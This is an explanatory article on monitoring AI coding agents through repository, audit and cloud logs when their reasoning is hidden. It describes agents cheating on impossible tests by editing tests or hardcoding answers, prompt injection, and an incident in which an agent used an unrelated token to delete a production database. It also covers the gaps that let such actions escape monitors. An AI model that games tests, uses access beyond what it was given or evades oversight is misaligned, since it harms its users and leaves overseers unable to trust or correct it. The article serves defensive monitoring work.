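# Monitoring AI coding agents by their effects when their reasoning cannot be seen

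## What can be seen when an agent's reasoning is hidden

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read and edit code, run commands and call other services over many steps. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent in the Cursor code editor. An organisation that uses an agent built by another company often cannot see the agent's reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes while working towards an action. The organisation can still see the agent's downstream effects, which are the changes and requests it causes in other systems, such as a push to a code repository, a call to a cloud provider, a network connection or a deployment. Indirect monitoring means inferring what an agent did from those effects, without the reasoning trace.

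How much anyone can infer depends on what each record contains and who holds it. A single routine work session can show most of this.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing login test, push the fix on a new branch (a separate line of changes in the repository) and deploy it to staging (a copy of the live system for trials). The model produces only text, so a surrounding program, the harness, carries out these actions. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as a loop that sends the user's input to the model and receives either a reply or a tool call, a request for an action such as opening a file or running a command. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* similarly describes the model as reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their output, manages permissions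 and ends the loop.

In outline, the harness sends the request to the model, which reasons about it and outputs a tool call to read the test file. The harness opens the file and returns the contents. After more reasoning, the model outputs a call to run the test, reads the failure, traces it to code that never refreshes an expired login token, and outputs a call to make an edit. A second test run passes. The agent then makes a commit, pushes it, runs a deployment command and sends the developer a closing message. OpenAI calls all of this one turn, however many rounds of model inference and tool calls it takes. If the developer writes again, the harness sends the earlier messages and tool calls along with the new request, so something the agent read early can still influence it much later.

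### Five layers of evidence

The reasoning trace is the layer closest to the decision. For the login task, it would contain the model's interpretation of the failure, the repairs it considered, and perhaps whether it noticed that staging shares a database with something important.

Messages are what the developer and the agent write to each other, including the request and the closing report. Between tool calls, some Claude models also write short progress updates for the person watching. In an example similar to the login task, Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* shows the model reporting that it has confirmed the token fault and is about to edit the authentication file. The model is describing its own work in these updates, so a monitor should treat them as claims to check.

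An action record is a log of the tools the agent called and the commands it ran, made where the agent runs. Here it would list the file reads, both test runs, the edit, the push and the deployment command in order, with the time of each.

Operating-system events are lower-level records, such as a process starting, a file changing or a machine trying to open a connection. Many companies already collect them with security software on their laptops and servers. Their weak point is attribution, which means establishing which agent, session or person caused an event. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* explains this difficulty using the experience of a software company that gave an agent to hundreds of its own developers. The agent works under the developer's account, inside processes that the developer launched, so security software cannot tell the agent's actions from the developer's.

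Other services keep the remaining layer of records. The code host's audit log (a service's own record of who did what and when) shows the push, and the cloud provider's audit log shows the calls that the deployment made. Ideally those calls appear under a sandbox role, a cloud identity with narrow permissions given to the agent or its isolated environment. Otherwise they may well appear under the developer's own identity. Network logs show egress, the traffic that leaves a machine or a private network. The deployment system records the version deployed and the time. An agent normally has no permission to edit these records, so they are the hardest layer to falsify. They are also the furthest from the agent's decisions, so an agent that reads files it should not have read, and does nothing with them, may leave no trace in this layer.

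Who holds each layer depends on where the agent runs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) presents Codex CLI as a local software agent, so it works on the user's own machine. Claude Code can also run in cloud sessions, away from employees' devices, according to Anthropic's monitoring guide.

| Layer | What the login task leaves there | Holder if the agent runs on the customer's machines | Holder if it runs on the vendor's machines |
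| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning trace | Grounds for choosing this fix | Vendor; the customer gets a summary at best | Vendor; the customer gets a summary at best |
| Messages | Request, progress notes, closing report | Vendor and developer; the customer's central logs only after set-up | Vendor; the developer reads them through the vendor's interface |
| Action record | File reads, test runs, edit, push and deployment commands | Customer, if it turns recording on | Vendor; the customer through an export |
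| Operating-system events | Processes, file changes, connection attempts | Customer, through its security software | Vendor |
| Records of other services | Push, cloud calls, deployment | Each service; the customer can usually read its own account's records | Much the same, except that egress leaves from the vendor's network |

A customer loses most in the right-hand column, where two layers that it could have collected itself depend on what the vendor agrees to hand over. Vendors do hand over a fair amount. OpenAI's *Governance* guide for Codex describes an interface that exports detailed activity logs for audits and investigations, and OpenAI makes such logs available to its Enterprise and Edu customers. Even so, it can become harder to tell who made a request. When employees call on Claude from a shared chat channel, the agent works under one identity for the whole organisation, and Anthropic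 warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to identify who asked.

### Why the reasoning does not arrive

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, return no readable thinking by default. Customers who ask for it get a summary written by a different model, and no display setting returns the raw text. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in an ordinary reply is unreliable, because several of the current models may refuse, with the refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction".

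OpenAI similarly withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request, according to its guide *Reasoning models* as it stood in June 2026, when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model. OpenAI's sample Codex configuration from September 2026 has a setting for these summaries with the values auto, concise, detailed and none. Customers can also see how many tokens (the fragments of text in which models write and vendors bill) went on reasoning, so they know how much reasoning they are paying for even though they cannot read it. In one example response in the June guide, reasoning took up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens.

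Both companies give brief reasons for restricting access to their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety, and Anthropic says it uses summaries to prevent misuse.

The encrypted copy puts the full reasoning on the customer's machine in a form that the customer cannot read. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains why in Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). The vendor's server does not always store a conversation between requests. In many set-ups the customer's program keeps the transcript and sends it back each time, and the encrypted block lets the server resume the earlier reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that he opened the session files Claude Code had saved to his disk, hoping to read the model's thinking, and found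 a 600-character signature and no text. He adds that full thinking output requires an enterprise agreement, so large customers may have access to it that ordinary customers lack.

If the agent runs on the vendor's machines, the customer has no session file to open, encrypted or not. The customer also has to set up logging for these sessions separately. According to Anthropic, settings that an administrator installs on employees' devices do not configure telemetry (the stream of usage and event data that a program sends to a collector) for Claude Code's cloud sessions. A company could therefore set up every laptop correctly and still receive no telemetry from its cloud sessions.

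Some reasoning never reaches the company's logs, even though a developer could in principle see a summary of it. Claude Code omits the thinking from its event for a model response. It also removes the thinking when an administrator chooses to log the complete requests and responses that pass between Claude Code and the model. Spencer Niemi notes on Elastic's site that Claude Code's telemetry is opt-in and redacts prompts and tool arguments until someone changes the settings. Cursor lets customers run their own scripts at fixed points in the agent's loop. Elastic used this feature to build its action record, which contains the tool calls but not the prompt or the reasoning.

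For these products, an organisation should plan on seeing a summary of the reasoning at best, and on having nothing in its central logs unless someone has set up a way to send it there. How much the raw trace would add to the other four layers is a separate question, which can be partly answered by measurement.

### What a monitor is trying to catch

An agent can do unwanted things for quite different reasons, and the evidence that exposes one of them may be useless for another.

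An agent can make an honest error, such as misreading a configuration file and deploying the login fix to the wrong staging server. Every step is within its permissions, so a rule that looks for forbidden actions does not detect the error. It is visible in the result, as a wrong version or a broken service.

An agent may also take unauthorised action while trying to do what the developer asked. For example, if the deployment fails because the agent lacks a permission, it might find another key in a settings file and use that. To recognise this as a violation, a monitor needs some statement of what the agent was allowed to do, and for a request as casual as "deploy it to staging" nobody may have written one.

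Manipulation occurs when an outsider steers the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, which *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as untrusted content that enters the model's prompt and overrides the intended instructions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent searches a mailbox and gets back a message that the search failed, with a request to delete a project folder to clear the cache. A coding agent might encounter such content in a README file in somebody else's repository or in the output of a tool.

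Different causes can produce the same effect. Suppose the records show that an agent read a file of credentials and then connected to an unfamiliar server. The configuration may have named an old server, the agent may have been trying to get around a refused permission, or a planted instruction may have told it to send the keys away. Depending on the cause, the right response ranges from correcting a line of configuration to replacing every key and searching for other victims. OpenAI acknowledges that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened and leave defenders to work out why its own product, Codex, did it.

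The text an agent read just before it went wrong, like its reasoning trace, may show whether it was manipulated. Zhang and colleagues recommend that monitors keep and inspect this text, which includes retrieved documents and tool outputs, along with the user's prompts. Few customers will have it unless they choose to save it. Elastic deliberately leaves file contents, prompts and model responses out of its log because this made engineers more willing to accept the rollout.

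### How to judge a monitor

Most monitoring of effects compares current activity with a baseline, the recorded pattern of ordinary activity. Elastic gives the example of coding agents reading settings files that contain credentials. Agents do this all the time to get connection details, so an alert on every read would be useless. But if a machine normally shows about four of these reads a day, twenty in an hour, in folders outside the project, are worth investigating. These numbers are an untested rule of thumb.

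Testing a monitoring rule would mean measuring its detection rate, the share of unwanted events that raise an alert, and its false alarm rate, the share of ordinary events that raise one. Suppose agents make 1,000 pushes in a month and 10 of them are unwanted. A rule that fires on 8 of those 10, and on 99 of the 990 ordinary pushes, has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The person on duty receives 107 alerts, but only 8 are for unwanted pushes, because ordinary pushes are so much more common.

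The other measure is detection lag, the time between an action and the moment someone responsible notices it. If an alert fires within a second of an action on Friday night but nobody reads it until Monday, the lag is more than two days.

### Four views

People who accept these points still disagree about what an organisation should do. Some think watching effects is enough, because harm to an organisation has to appear in its repositories, cloud accounts, network or deployments, which already keep logs. Others think the agent's actions must be recorded at source, because effects alone do not show whether the agent or the developer acted, and they miss anything that never left the machine. A third group thinks a monitor needs access to the reasoning, because only the trace can show what the agent is trying to do, possibly before it acts. A fourth group thinks limiting what the agent can access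 matters more than detection, because an agent without the key to the live system cannot use that key to damage it, even if people are slow to read the logs.

The views differ on whether effects carry enough information to separate the rare bad push from the hundreds of ordinary ones that resemble it. The alternative is that avoiding false alarms requires seeing the agent's commands or reasoning, or narrowing its permissions until few events need judging. The views also differ on whether anyone can notice a downstream effect soon enough to matter, since the agent has already acted by then.

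## The case for watching effects: code repositories

The argument that watching effects is enough starts from the fact that a model produces only text. It cannot delete a database or publish a company's source code until the agent runs a command or calls a service. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) state this premise in *EPISTEME*: "Every consequence is mediated through tool calls."

The services that hold an organisation's code and run its live systems usually log such actions already. On this view, an organisation that reads those logs well need not care which company built the agent, or whether the agent's reasoning is hidden, encrypted or misleading. The same logs also reveal carelessness by employees and the use of stolen passwords, so reading them is useful even if the agents do nothing wrong.

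This is a good argument, but it establishes only that harm leaves a trace. Bobadilla and colleagues accept the premise but reject the conclusion, because somebody still has to recognise the trace and explain it.

Code repositories are a favourable place to test the view because most of a coding agent's output ends up in one, and few other systems keep such a detailed history.

### What Git and its host record

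Most software teams use Git to track versions of their code. Git stores each version as a commit, which contains a snapshot of the project's files, a message, a pointer to the previous commit, and the dated names of the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who recorded it. These are usually the same person. Git computes a commit's identifier from all of this, so altering an old commit changes its identifier and that of every later commit built on it. A branch is a movable label on the newest commit in a line of work. Reviewers read diffs, which list the lines added and removed between two commits.

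Each local copy of a repository also has a reflog, a list of the commits that its branches have pointed to. If an agent resets a branch and work seems to vanish, a developer can usually recover it through the reflog. But the reflog is poor evidence because a push does not send it to the host, old entries expire, and an agent that can write to the folder can delete it.

The hosting service records who logged in, which Git does not. On GitHub, the most widely used host, each entry in the audit log shows the account that acted, the action, the repository, the country and the time. According to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, entries for actions outside the website also show how the user authenticated. Administrators can search for everything done with one access token, a string that a program presents instead of a password. The log also covers changes to teams, roles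 and protected branches (branches with extra rules, such as compulsory review).

GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists Git events for clones (copying a whole repository), fetches (downloading new commits) and pushes. Each event includes the account, the token, the repository and whether the repository is public. The list has no field for the branch, the commits or whether someone forced the push. An administrator could learn that an account pushed to the payments repository at 02:10, but not what it pushed. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a separate page that does show what changed. It lists pushes, merges, forced pushes, and the creation and deletion of branches, links each to a logged-in user, and lets the reader compare the repository before and after each change.

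How long the records last matters as much as what they contain. GitHub keeps most audit log entries for 180 days but Git events, such as clones, for only seven, according to GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*. A company that first suspects an agent two weeks after the event can still read the commits and see that someone added a new app. To find out who cloned the repository, however, it can no longer rely on GitHub's log and would need a copy it had saved to its own storage as events arrived.

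Code normally reaches the main branch through a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another after review. When a user merges a pull request in the browser, GitHub omits the resulting push from the Git events it exports and from those that other programs can request. A monitoring rule that relies on the exported events would miss the usual way an agent's code gets into the product.

### Signals and their innocent explanations

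No single GitHub page shows everything a monitor might look for.

| Signal | Where GitHub shows it |
| --- | --- |
| Forced push, or push to an unexpected branch | Activity view |
| New remote (the address of another copy) | Nowhere; the setting stays in the local copy |
| New repository in the organisation | Audit log |
| Many clones in a short time | Audit log, for seven days |
| Edited workflow, dependency list, test or agent instructions | Diff |
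| Removed deployment rule, or new secret, webhook or app | Audit log |
| Burst of commits | Activity view; the dates inside commits come from the client |

An ordinary push adds commits to the end of a branch. A forced push replaces the branch's history, which can remove commits. An agent might overwrite a colleague's work this way by mistake, or deliberately remove a commit that would expose its misbehavior. But developers also force pushes for ordinary reasons, such as tidying their own branches before review. DevClass quotes a developer who disliked GitHub's activity view because some people use forced pushes to delete keys they committed by accident. 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* describes a case where members of a telecoms standards project wanted to replace a commit message because their code editor had inserted a false line. Replacing a message that is already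 on the host normally takes a forced push. The branch is probably the best guide to which cases matter. A forced push to a branch the agent created an hour ago is routine, but one to the main branch is worth checking.

In the login task, the expected effect is a push to one new branch. A push to the release branch could mean that the agent misread the request or followed a planted instruction, or that the same bug needed fixing in two places. If nobody has written down the task's scope, branch names are a crude substitute. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, found that several agents start their branch names with a fixed prefix, such as "codex/" or "copilot/". An organisation could require its agents to push only to branches with the right prefix, and investigate any push that goes elsewhere.

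New remotes are harder to watch. An agent that adds a remote in a stranger's account and pushes to it has copied code out of the company. The company's audit log normally won't record the push, because it goes to the stranger's account, so the network logs are a better place to look. Developers also add outside remotes legitimately when they contribute to open-source projects. GitHub's log does record cloning and the creation of repositories inside the organisation. A new public repository could be a leak or a planned release, and an account that clones forty repositories in ten minutes may be stealing them or may belong to a build server.

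Build workflows are files in the repository that list the commands the host runs when code changes. These commands often have access to passwords and deployment keys, so someone who can edit a workflow may be able to print those keys, skip a security check or deploy unreviewed code. Most edits just add a test step or update a tool. Teams also run agents from inside workflows, so setting up an agent can require such an edit. The removal of a deployment protection rule, such as one that requires a person's approval before code goes live, should be easier to judge because GitHub logs it separately and few coding tasks call for it.

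The agent's own instruction files deserve similar attention. Files such as CLAUDE.md contain directions that the harness adds to the model's prompt, and some configuration files list which actions the agent may take without asking. A bad line in one of these files can affect every later session in that repository. But an agent's edit to them may be harmless, because Robbes and colleagues note that agents commonly write these files themselves to summarise a project.

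Software projects list the outside packages they depend on, and a change to that list can bring a malicious package into the product. But developers routinely ask agents to update packages, and automated programs such as Dependabot were doing it before coding agents existed, so an alert on every change would be useless. Adding a package the organisation has never used is a more informative signal than updating an existing one, although a new version can be malicious too.

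Deleted or weakened tests are an obvious sign of cheating, because an agent that cannot fix the code can remove the check that fails. An experiment by Bobadilla and colleagues helps show how much a monitor would catch by watching for this. They gave two openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, tasks from the ImpossibleBench benchmark, whose tests contradict the specification. An agent can pass these tests only by cheating, and the right response is to report the faulty test.

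The agents cheated in 49 of the 400 completed runs. In 16 of these they edited the test file. In the other 33 they left the tests alone and tailored the code to pass them, for example by returning the expected answer for the one input that the faulty test checked. An alert on edited tests would have missed two-thirds of the cheating. The share missed would have depended heavily on the model, since Qwen edited the tests in 13 of its 18 cheating runs and Mistral in only 3 of 31. Some of the edits may have been repairs, because in four runs the test file was broken and could not run.

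The tailored code would still appear in a diff, where a careful reader could find it, but might not. Bobadilla and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ye, Zou, Yu and Shi, *Coding with "enemy"*, for the finding that 94% of human developers fail to detect sabotage by a coding agent. This is a serious problem for relying on effects alone, because people may accept a harmful change even when the repository records it completely. Automated checks could do better, since the figure concerns only human vigilance, but an organisation should not rely on ordinary code review to catch deliberate sabotage. Harm spread over many small changes is even harder to see in any single one.

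New access keys and connections matter because they can outlast the session. A webhook, for instance, keeps notifying another server whenever something happens in a repository. A secret is a password or key that the host stores for use in workflows. An intruder steering an agent could install an app or create a token and come back later. Legitimate deployments also need secrets and apps, and careful teams replace their keys regularly. These events are probably much rarer than pushes in most organisations, so a person may be able to check each one against a known request.

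A burst of commits could come from an agent stuck in a loop, someone misusing the agent's account at night, or a developer running several agents in parallel. Agents also work differently, so a baseline built on one can mislead when applied to another. Robbes and colleagues report that by 20 October 2025 developers had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests but only 63.2% of Copilot's. When draft pull requests were excluded, Copilot's rate was 93.1%. Codex tends to revise its work in private before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens one early and revises in public. A monitor that treated Copilot's unmerged drafts as a sign of trouble would mostly be detecting this difference in workflow.

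### Attribution: who made the commit?

Git does not check the names in a commit, so whoever configures the program that makes the commit can choose them. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) gives four settings that put "Claude Code" and an Anthropic email address in the author and committer fields, so that the history shows which commits the agent made. The same settings could hold any other name and address. Cryptographic signatures on commits are stronger evidence, but an agent that works under a developer's account may be able to sign with the developer's key.

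Many agents instead mark their work with a "Co-authored-by" line at the end of the commit message. This line is ordinary text, so it can be missing from an agent's commit or present on a human's. False credits appeared on a large scale in spring 2026. The release notes for Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* describe a new default setting that adds Copilot as co-author when Copilot has changed the user's files. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* dates the switch to April 16 and reports that the line appeared even for users who had disabled the editor's AI features. According to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*, Microsoft turned the setting off by default in version 1.119 after developers complained that Copilot was getting credit for commits they had written without it. A count of Copilot's commits from those weeks therefore probably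 includes some human work.

Robbes and colleagues tried to recognise agents from the outside, using public repositories on GitHub. They read the documentation of known agents, examined repositories that used them, and kept the markers that returned enough results without too many false matches. The markers fall into a few groups:

- **Files:** instruction or configuration files such as CLAUDE.md, or a folder named .cursor.
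- **Commits:** known names and addresses among authors and co-authors. Claude Code's usual address had about 2.7 million matches in October 2025.
- **Branches:** prefixes such as "codex/", with about 2.1 million matches.
- **Labels:** tags on pull requests, such as "codex", with about 2.3 million matches.

The counts are approximate and can include false matches and multiple matches from the same repository. In a separate study of adoption, Robbes and colleagues estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025.

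These markers miss a lot of agent work. More than 40% of the projects with some sign of an agent had none in their commits. Developers may have hardly used the agent, or they may have committed its work by hand. Some products let users turn off the co-author line, and Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that tell the agent never to sign a commit. About 20% of projects with agent files exclude all of them from the repository. Markers can also give false matches. The agent Aider often uses a file called CONVENTIONS.md, but so many teams use that name for their own coding rules that Robbes and colleagues dropped it as a marker. Other markers become less specific over time. AGENTS.md once indicated Codex, but many agents now read it.

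A company can identify agents more reliably than a researcher searching public projects, because it can choose its agents and enforce their settings. Labels are useful for counting ordinary work, but they only help identify agents whose operators leave the labels in place, so they are weak against anyone who wants to hide an agent's work.

The actor field in GitHub's audit log is more reliable, because it comes from a login. The log now identifies some agents too. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, owners of an enterprise account can filter the log for Copilot's activity over the last 180 days. Each of these events has the field actor_is_agent set to true and names the person who started the agent. If the event came from an agent session, it also includes the session's identifier. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists actor_is_agent even for a change of billing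 plan, so GitHub has added the field to ordinary entries. The organisation-level list does not include it for pushes.

GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that each commit by Copilot's cloud agent lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. The commit message also links to the session's logs, so a reviewer who finds a strange change can see how the agent arrived at it and learn much more than from the diff alone. GitHub is also previewing, for some enterprise customers, a stream of Copilot requests and responses, with each record limited to 1 MB. These features help because they add a record of actions or messages to the effects, so they are arguably a better argument for recording at source than for watching effects alone.

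All of this works because GitHub runs both the agent and the log. The agents-only filter, as documented, covers only Copilot. If Claude Code or Codex runs on a laptop and pushes with the developer's saved login, GitHub would normally log the push under the developer's name, so its log has the same attribution problem as the laptop's security software.

An organisation can narrow this gap without the vendor's help by giving each agent its own account or access token and stopping it from using the developer's. A search for that token then returns the agent's activity on the host, subject to the same retention limits. If twenty agents share a token, the log again shows only that one of them acted. Ideally, the token is also specific to the session or task.

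### What never reaches the repository

An agent can open every file in a project without creating a commit. The audit log may record that someone cloned the repository, but it cannot record which files the agent opened in the local copy.

Most of an agent's actions may change nothing. In the tests by Bobadilla and colleagues, the two models made 6,998 tool calls, and only 30% of them changed anything. The rest mainly read files and ran tests. In 72 of Qwen's 197 completed runs, the agent read the files, ran the tests and stopped without changing any files. That was often reasonable, because the tasks were impossible to complete honestly. But an agent that spent the session looking for passwords would also leave the files unchanged.

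Some changes may also never reach the shared repository. Work that the agent doesn't commit and push stays on the machine where the agent ran. Teams tell Git to ignore certain files, commonly including local settings that contain passwords, and edits to those files do not appear in any diff. If an agent writes a harmful script, runs it and deletes it before the next commit, Git has no record that the script existed.

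An agent can act on other systems without changing any local files, for example by deleting a cloud database or sending a file to an outside server. It can also deploy code straight from the local copy, so the running version may not match any commit on the host.

The commits that do arrive also lack context. Robbes and colleagues point out that a commit contains only the final output. The developer's original request is usually missing, unless the developer assigned the agent a written issue on GitHub. The commit also does not show whether the developer watched each step, edited the code afterwards or accepted it unread. In the login task, the repository might contain a two-line fix on a sensibly named branch. If the agent had found another key in a settings file and used it to deploy, those two lines would look the same, and the first useful evidence would be in the cloud provider's log.

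## The case for watching effects: cloud accounts

An agent that deploys the login fix with a borrowed key has to send its requests to the cloud provider, which checks the key and usually records each request. Cloud accounts also hold the databases and live systems where an agent can do the most damage, so they are a harder test of whether watching effects is enough. The best documented of these records is CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS). How much it reveals about an agent depends largely on whose credentials the agent used.

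### How an agent gets into the account

AWS credentials belong either to a user, which can have long-lived keys, or to a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on ("assume") for a limited time.

The easiest arrangement is to let the agent use the developer's credentials. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro run on the developer's machine and can use any credentials configured there. AWS warns that developers often give agents their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. The log then records everything the agent does under the developer's identity.

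A long-lived key works until somebody revokes it, and the log shows the key's owner no matter who uses it. People leave these keys in scripts and settings files, where an agent can find them.

Temporary credentials for a sandbox role make attribution much easier. Before the agent starts work, the harness or hosting platform assumes the role and receives the credentials, which expire after an hour in AWS's sample code. The log shows the role and session name. If only agents use that role, every call under it came from an agent or from someone who took an agent's credentials.

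### A token in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, the agent ran into credentials that did not match. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

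Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and it agrees on the main facts. The token was valid and gave access to everything in the customer's account, and Railway's system handled the request as it would one from a deployment script. Both men published the command, which contains the token and the volume's identifier but nothing that marks the sender as an agent.

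Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that nobody can limit Railway's tokens by environment or type of operation. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover only one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Railway recovered the data after Crane's post. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that users would have 48 hours to undo deletions requested by programs, as they already did for deletions made on its website.

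The token was for managing domains, which doesn't involve deleting volumes, so a baseline of its past use could have made the deletion stand out. Any alert based on that baseline would still have come after the volume was deleted.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible and, if true, means the agent acted without authorisation in pursuit of its assigned task. But the agent wrote it after the deletion, and neither account includes a reasoning trace to compare it with.

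### One record, field by field

AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* includes a record of a user, Mary Major, running a command that starts a log. The field definitions come mainly from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

| Field | Example | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| userIdentity | User Mary_Major | Whose credentials made the request | Somebody else, or an agent, may be using them |
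| sessionContext (part of userIdentity) | Session began at 21:11:57 | When the session started and, for a role, which role it was | The session's name is only as reliable as whoever chose it |
| eventTime | 21:33:41 | When AWS completed the request | The record may arrive much later |
| sourceIPAddress | 192.0.2.0 | The network address that sent the request | Many machines can share an address |
| userAgent | AWS command-line program on Linux | The client program, which need not be an AI agent | The client supplies this text and can change it |
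| eventSource and eventName | CloudTrail, StartLogging | The service and the action | The reason for the action is missing |
| requestParameters and resources | The log named myTrail | The target of the action | CloudTrail normally omits parameters larger than 100 KB |
| errorCode | Present only after an error | Whether AWS refused the request | Some services report errors in another field |

If an agent had run the same command in Mary Major's terminal, the record could have looked identical. Its fields identify credentials, a machine's address and a client program, all of which a developer's agent normally shares with the developer.

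The record also omits the results of read requests. A monitor can see that a role was used to request a list of the account's other roles, but not which roles AWS returned. To judge what an agent learned, someone would have to work out what the list contained at the time.

CloudTrail separates management events, such as creating a role or deleting a database, from data events, such as reading a stored file. It records data events only if the customer turns that on.

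### Labels that identify an agent

Several agents may use one role, so an organisation needs another way to tell their sessions apart. The simplest is the session name, which appears after the role's name in each record. Whoever assumes the role chooses the session name, although the role's rules can require a particular one.

Session tags, which are labels such as "AccessType: AI", appear in the record of the request to assume the role. AWS cautions that many later records omit them and recommends filtering by the agent role's name first. AWS also says that tags last for one session and do not pass to a second role unless the organisation configures them to.

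Source identity lasts longer. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change it during a session, and it persists when someone uses that session to assume another role. The records of later calls include it (AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* shows where), so an investigator can follow one person or agent through a series of roles. However, CloudTrail does not capture it when an AWS service acts on the user's behalf.

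AWS does not check that a source identity is true. An agent that assumes a role itself may be able to choose its own source identity, so the harness should assume the role first, and the role's rules should restrict which source identities it accepts. In the login task, the harness could use a role reserved for agents, name the session after the task, and set the source identity to the developer's username. A single record would then identify the role, the task and the person. Calls made with any other key the agent found would lack these labels.

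Cloud providers have also started to mark calls that agents make through the providers' own tools. AWS runs servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. When an agent uses one of these servers, AWS attaches two values to the request, one showing that it came through an MCP server and the other identifying the server. According to AWS, callers cannot forge these values. Administrators can write access rules that depend on them, such as a rule that lets a developer delete stored files directly but not through an agent. CloudTrail records the server's name in the fields for the invoking service, the source address and the client.

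However, in AWS's sample record the server's name replaces the caller's network address, so the record cannot show that someone is using stolen credentials from an unfamiliar place. AWS documents a separate record of the tool call, with fields for the source address and an MCP session identifier. It also contains an exact copy of the request's parameters, which makes it close to an action record for calls through that server.

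An agent can also bypass the markers without trying to hide anything. When it runs an AWS command in the shell, the request goes straight to AWS with the credentials on the machine. The request carries no MCP marker, so access rules that depend on the marker do not apply.

Google and Microsoft have comparable features. Google Cloud says that calls through Google's MCP servers appear in its audit logs under a service name ending in "/mcp". It treats these as data access logs, which customers have to enable.

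Administrators can filter the sign-in logs in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, by a field called isAgent. For some agents, Microsoft also records a parent identifier, which links a running copy to the agent that provisioned it. Microsoft connected the feature to Entra Agent ID, which initially covered agents built with two Microsoft products. A coding agent that uses a developer's saved login would presumably still appear in the logs as the developer.

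### A sandbox role for one storage bucket

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a script that reads monthly reports from a bucket, which is AWS's term for a container of stored files. The harness gives the agent a sandbox role called report-reader, which can read only that bucket. The role can also list the account's roles, because someone copied its permissions from an older project. The company has turned on data events for the bucket. The log in this example is invented, but it uses real AWS calls.

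| Time | Call | Source address | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02:10 | AssumeRole: report-reader, session task-4821 | 198.51.100.7 | Allowed |
| 14:02:31 | GetObject: one file in the reports bucket | 198.51.100.7 | Allowed |
| 14:03:05 | GetCallerIdentity | 198.51.100.7 | Allowed |
| 14:03:12 | ListRoles | 198.51.100.7 | Allowed |
| 14:03:40 | AssumeRole: staging-deployer | 198.51.100.7 | AccessDenied |
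| 14:19:22 | GetCallerIdentity | 203.0.113.64 | Allowed |
| 14:19:25 | GetObject: first of 400 files in the reports bucket | 203.0.113.64 | Allowed |

The harness assumes the role and the agent reads a file, as the task requires. These entries are mainly useful for comparison with the others, because they show the session's name and the sandbox's usual address.

GetCallerIdentity returns the AWS identity that the current credentials belong to. AWS allows the call regardless of that identity's permissions. An intruder with a stolen key would want this information, but so would a developer or an agent trying to work out why a command had failed. The call is therefore weak evidence of anything, and alerting on every use would probably annoy people more than it helped them.

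Listing the account's roles is somewhat more suspicious, because the repair does not require it. It shows that something using the session looked for other identities and that the role's permissions contain a mistake. But an innocent agent may well list things to understand its surroundings, sometimes because its user asked. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the blogger alexeyondata describes telling Claude Code in February 2026 to go through his AWS account and identify duplicate resources. A log of that work would probably look like an intruder surveying the account.

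The refused request for staging-deployer is better evidence. It shows an attempt to gain permissions outside the task, identifies the role, and shows that AWS blocked it. The agent might have been following a planted instruction, looking for a way around an obstacle, or running a test script from the repository that always tries to assume the role. The cloud log does not show whether the request came from a script or from a command the agent wrote, but the action record would.

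At 14:19 the same session appears at an unfamiliar address. An agent that is only exploring its environment would not normally cause this. The new address suggests that the credentials have left the sandbox, and the large number of files makes theft more plausible. But the cause could still be innocent. The sandbox may have moved to another machine, the company's network may send traffic through several addresses, or a developer may have copied the credentials to a laptop to investigate the failure.

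If the record includes the access key's identifier, it can help here. If calls with the same temporary key are still coming from the old address at 14:20, the sandbox has probably not moved, and either the network uses both addresses or two machines have the credentials. A company that knows its own outgoing addresses can check this quickly. If the new address is not among them, revoking the session is a sensible precaution, because the harness can give the agent new credentials.

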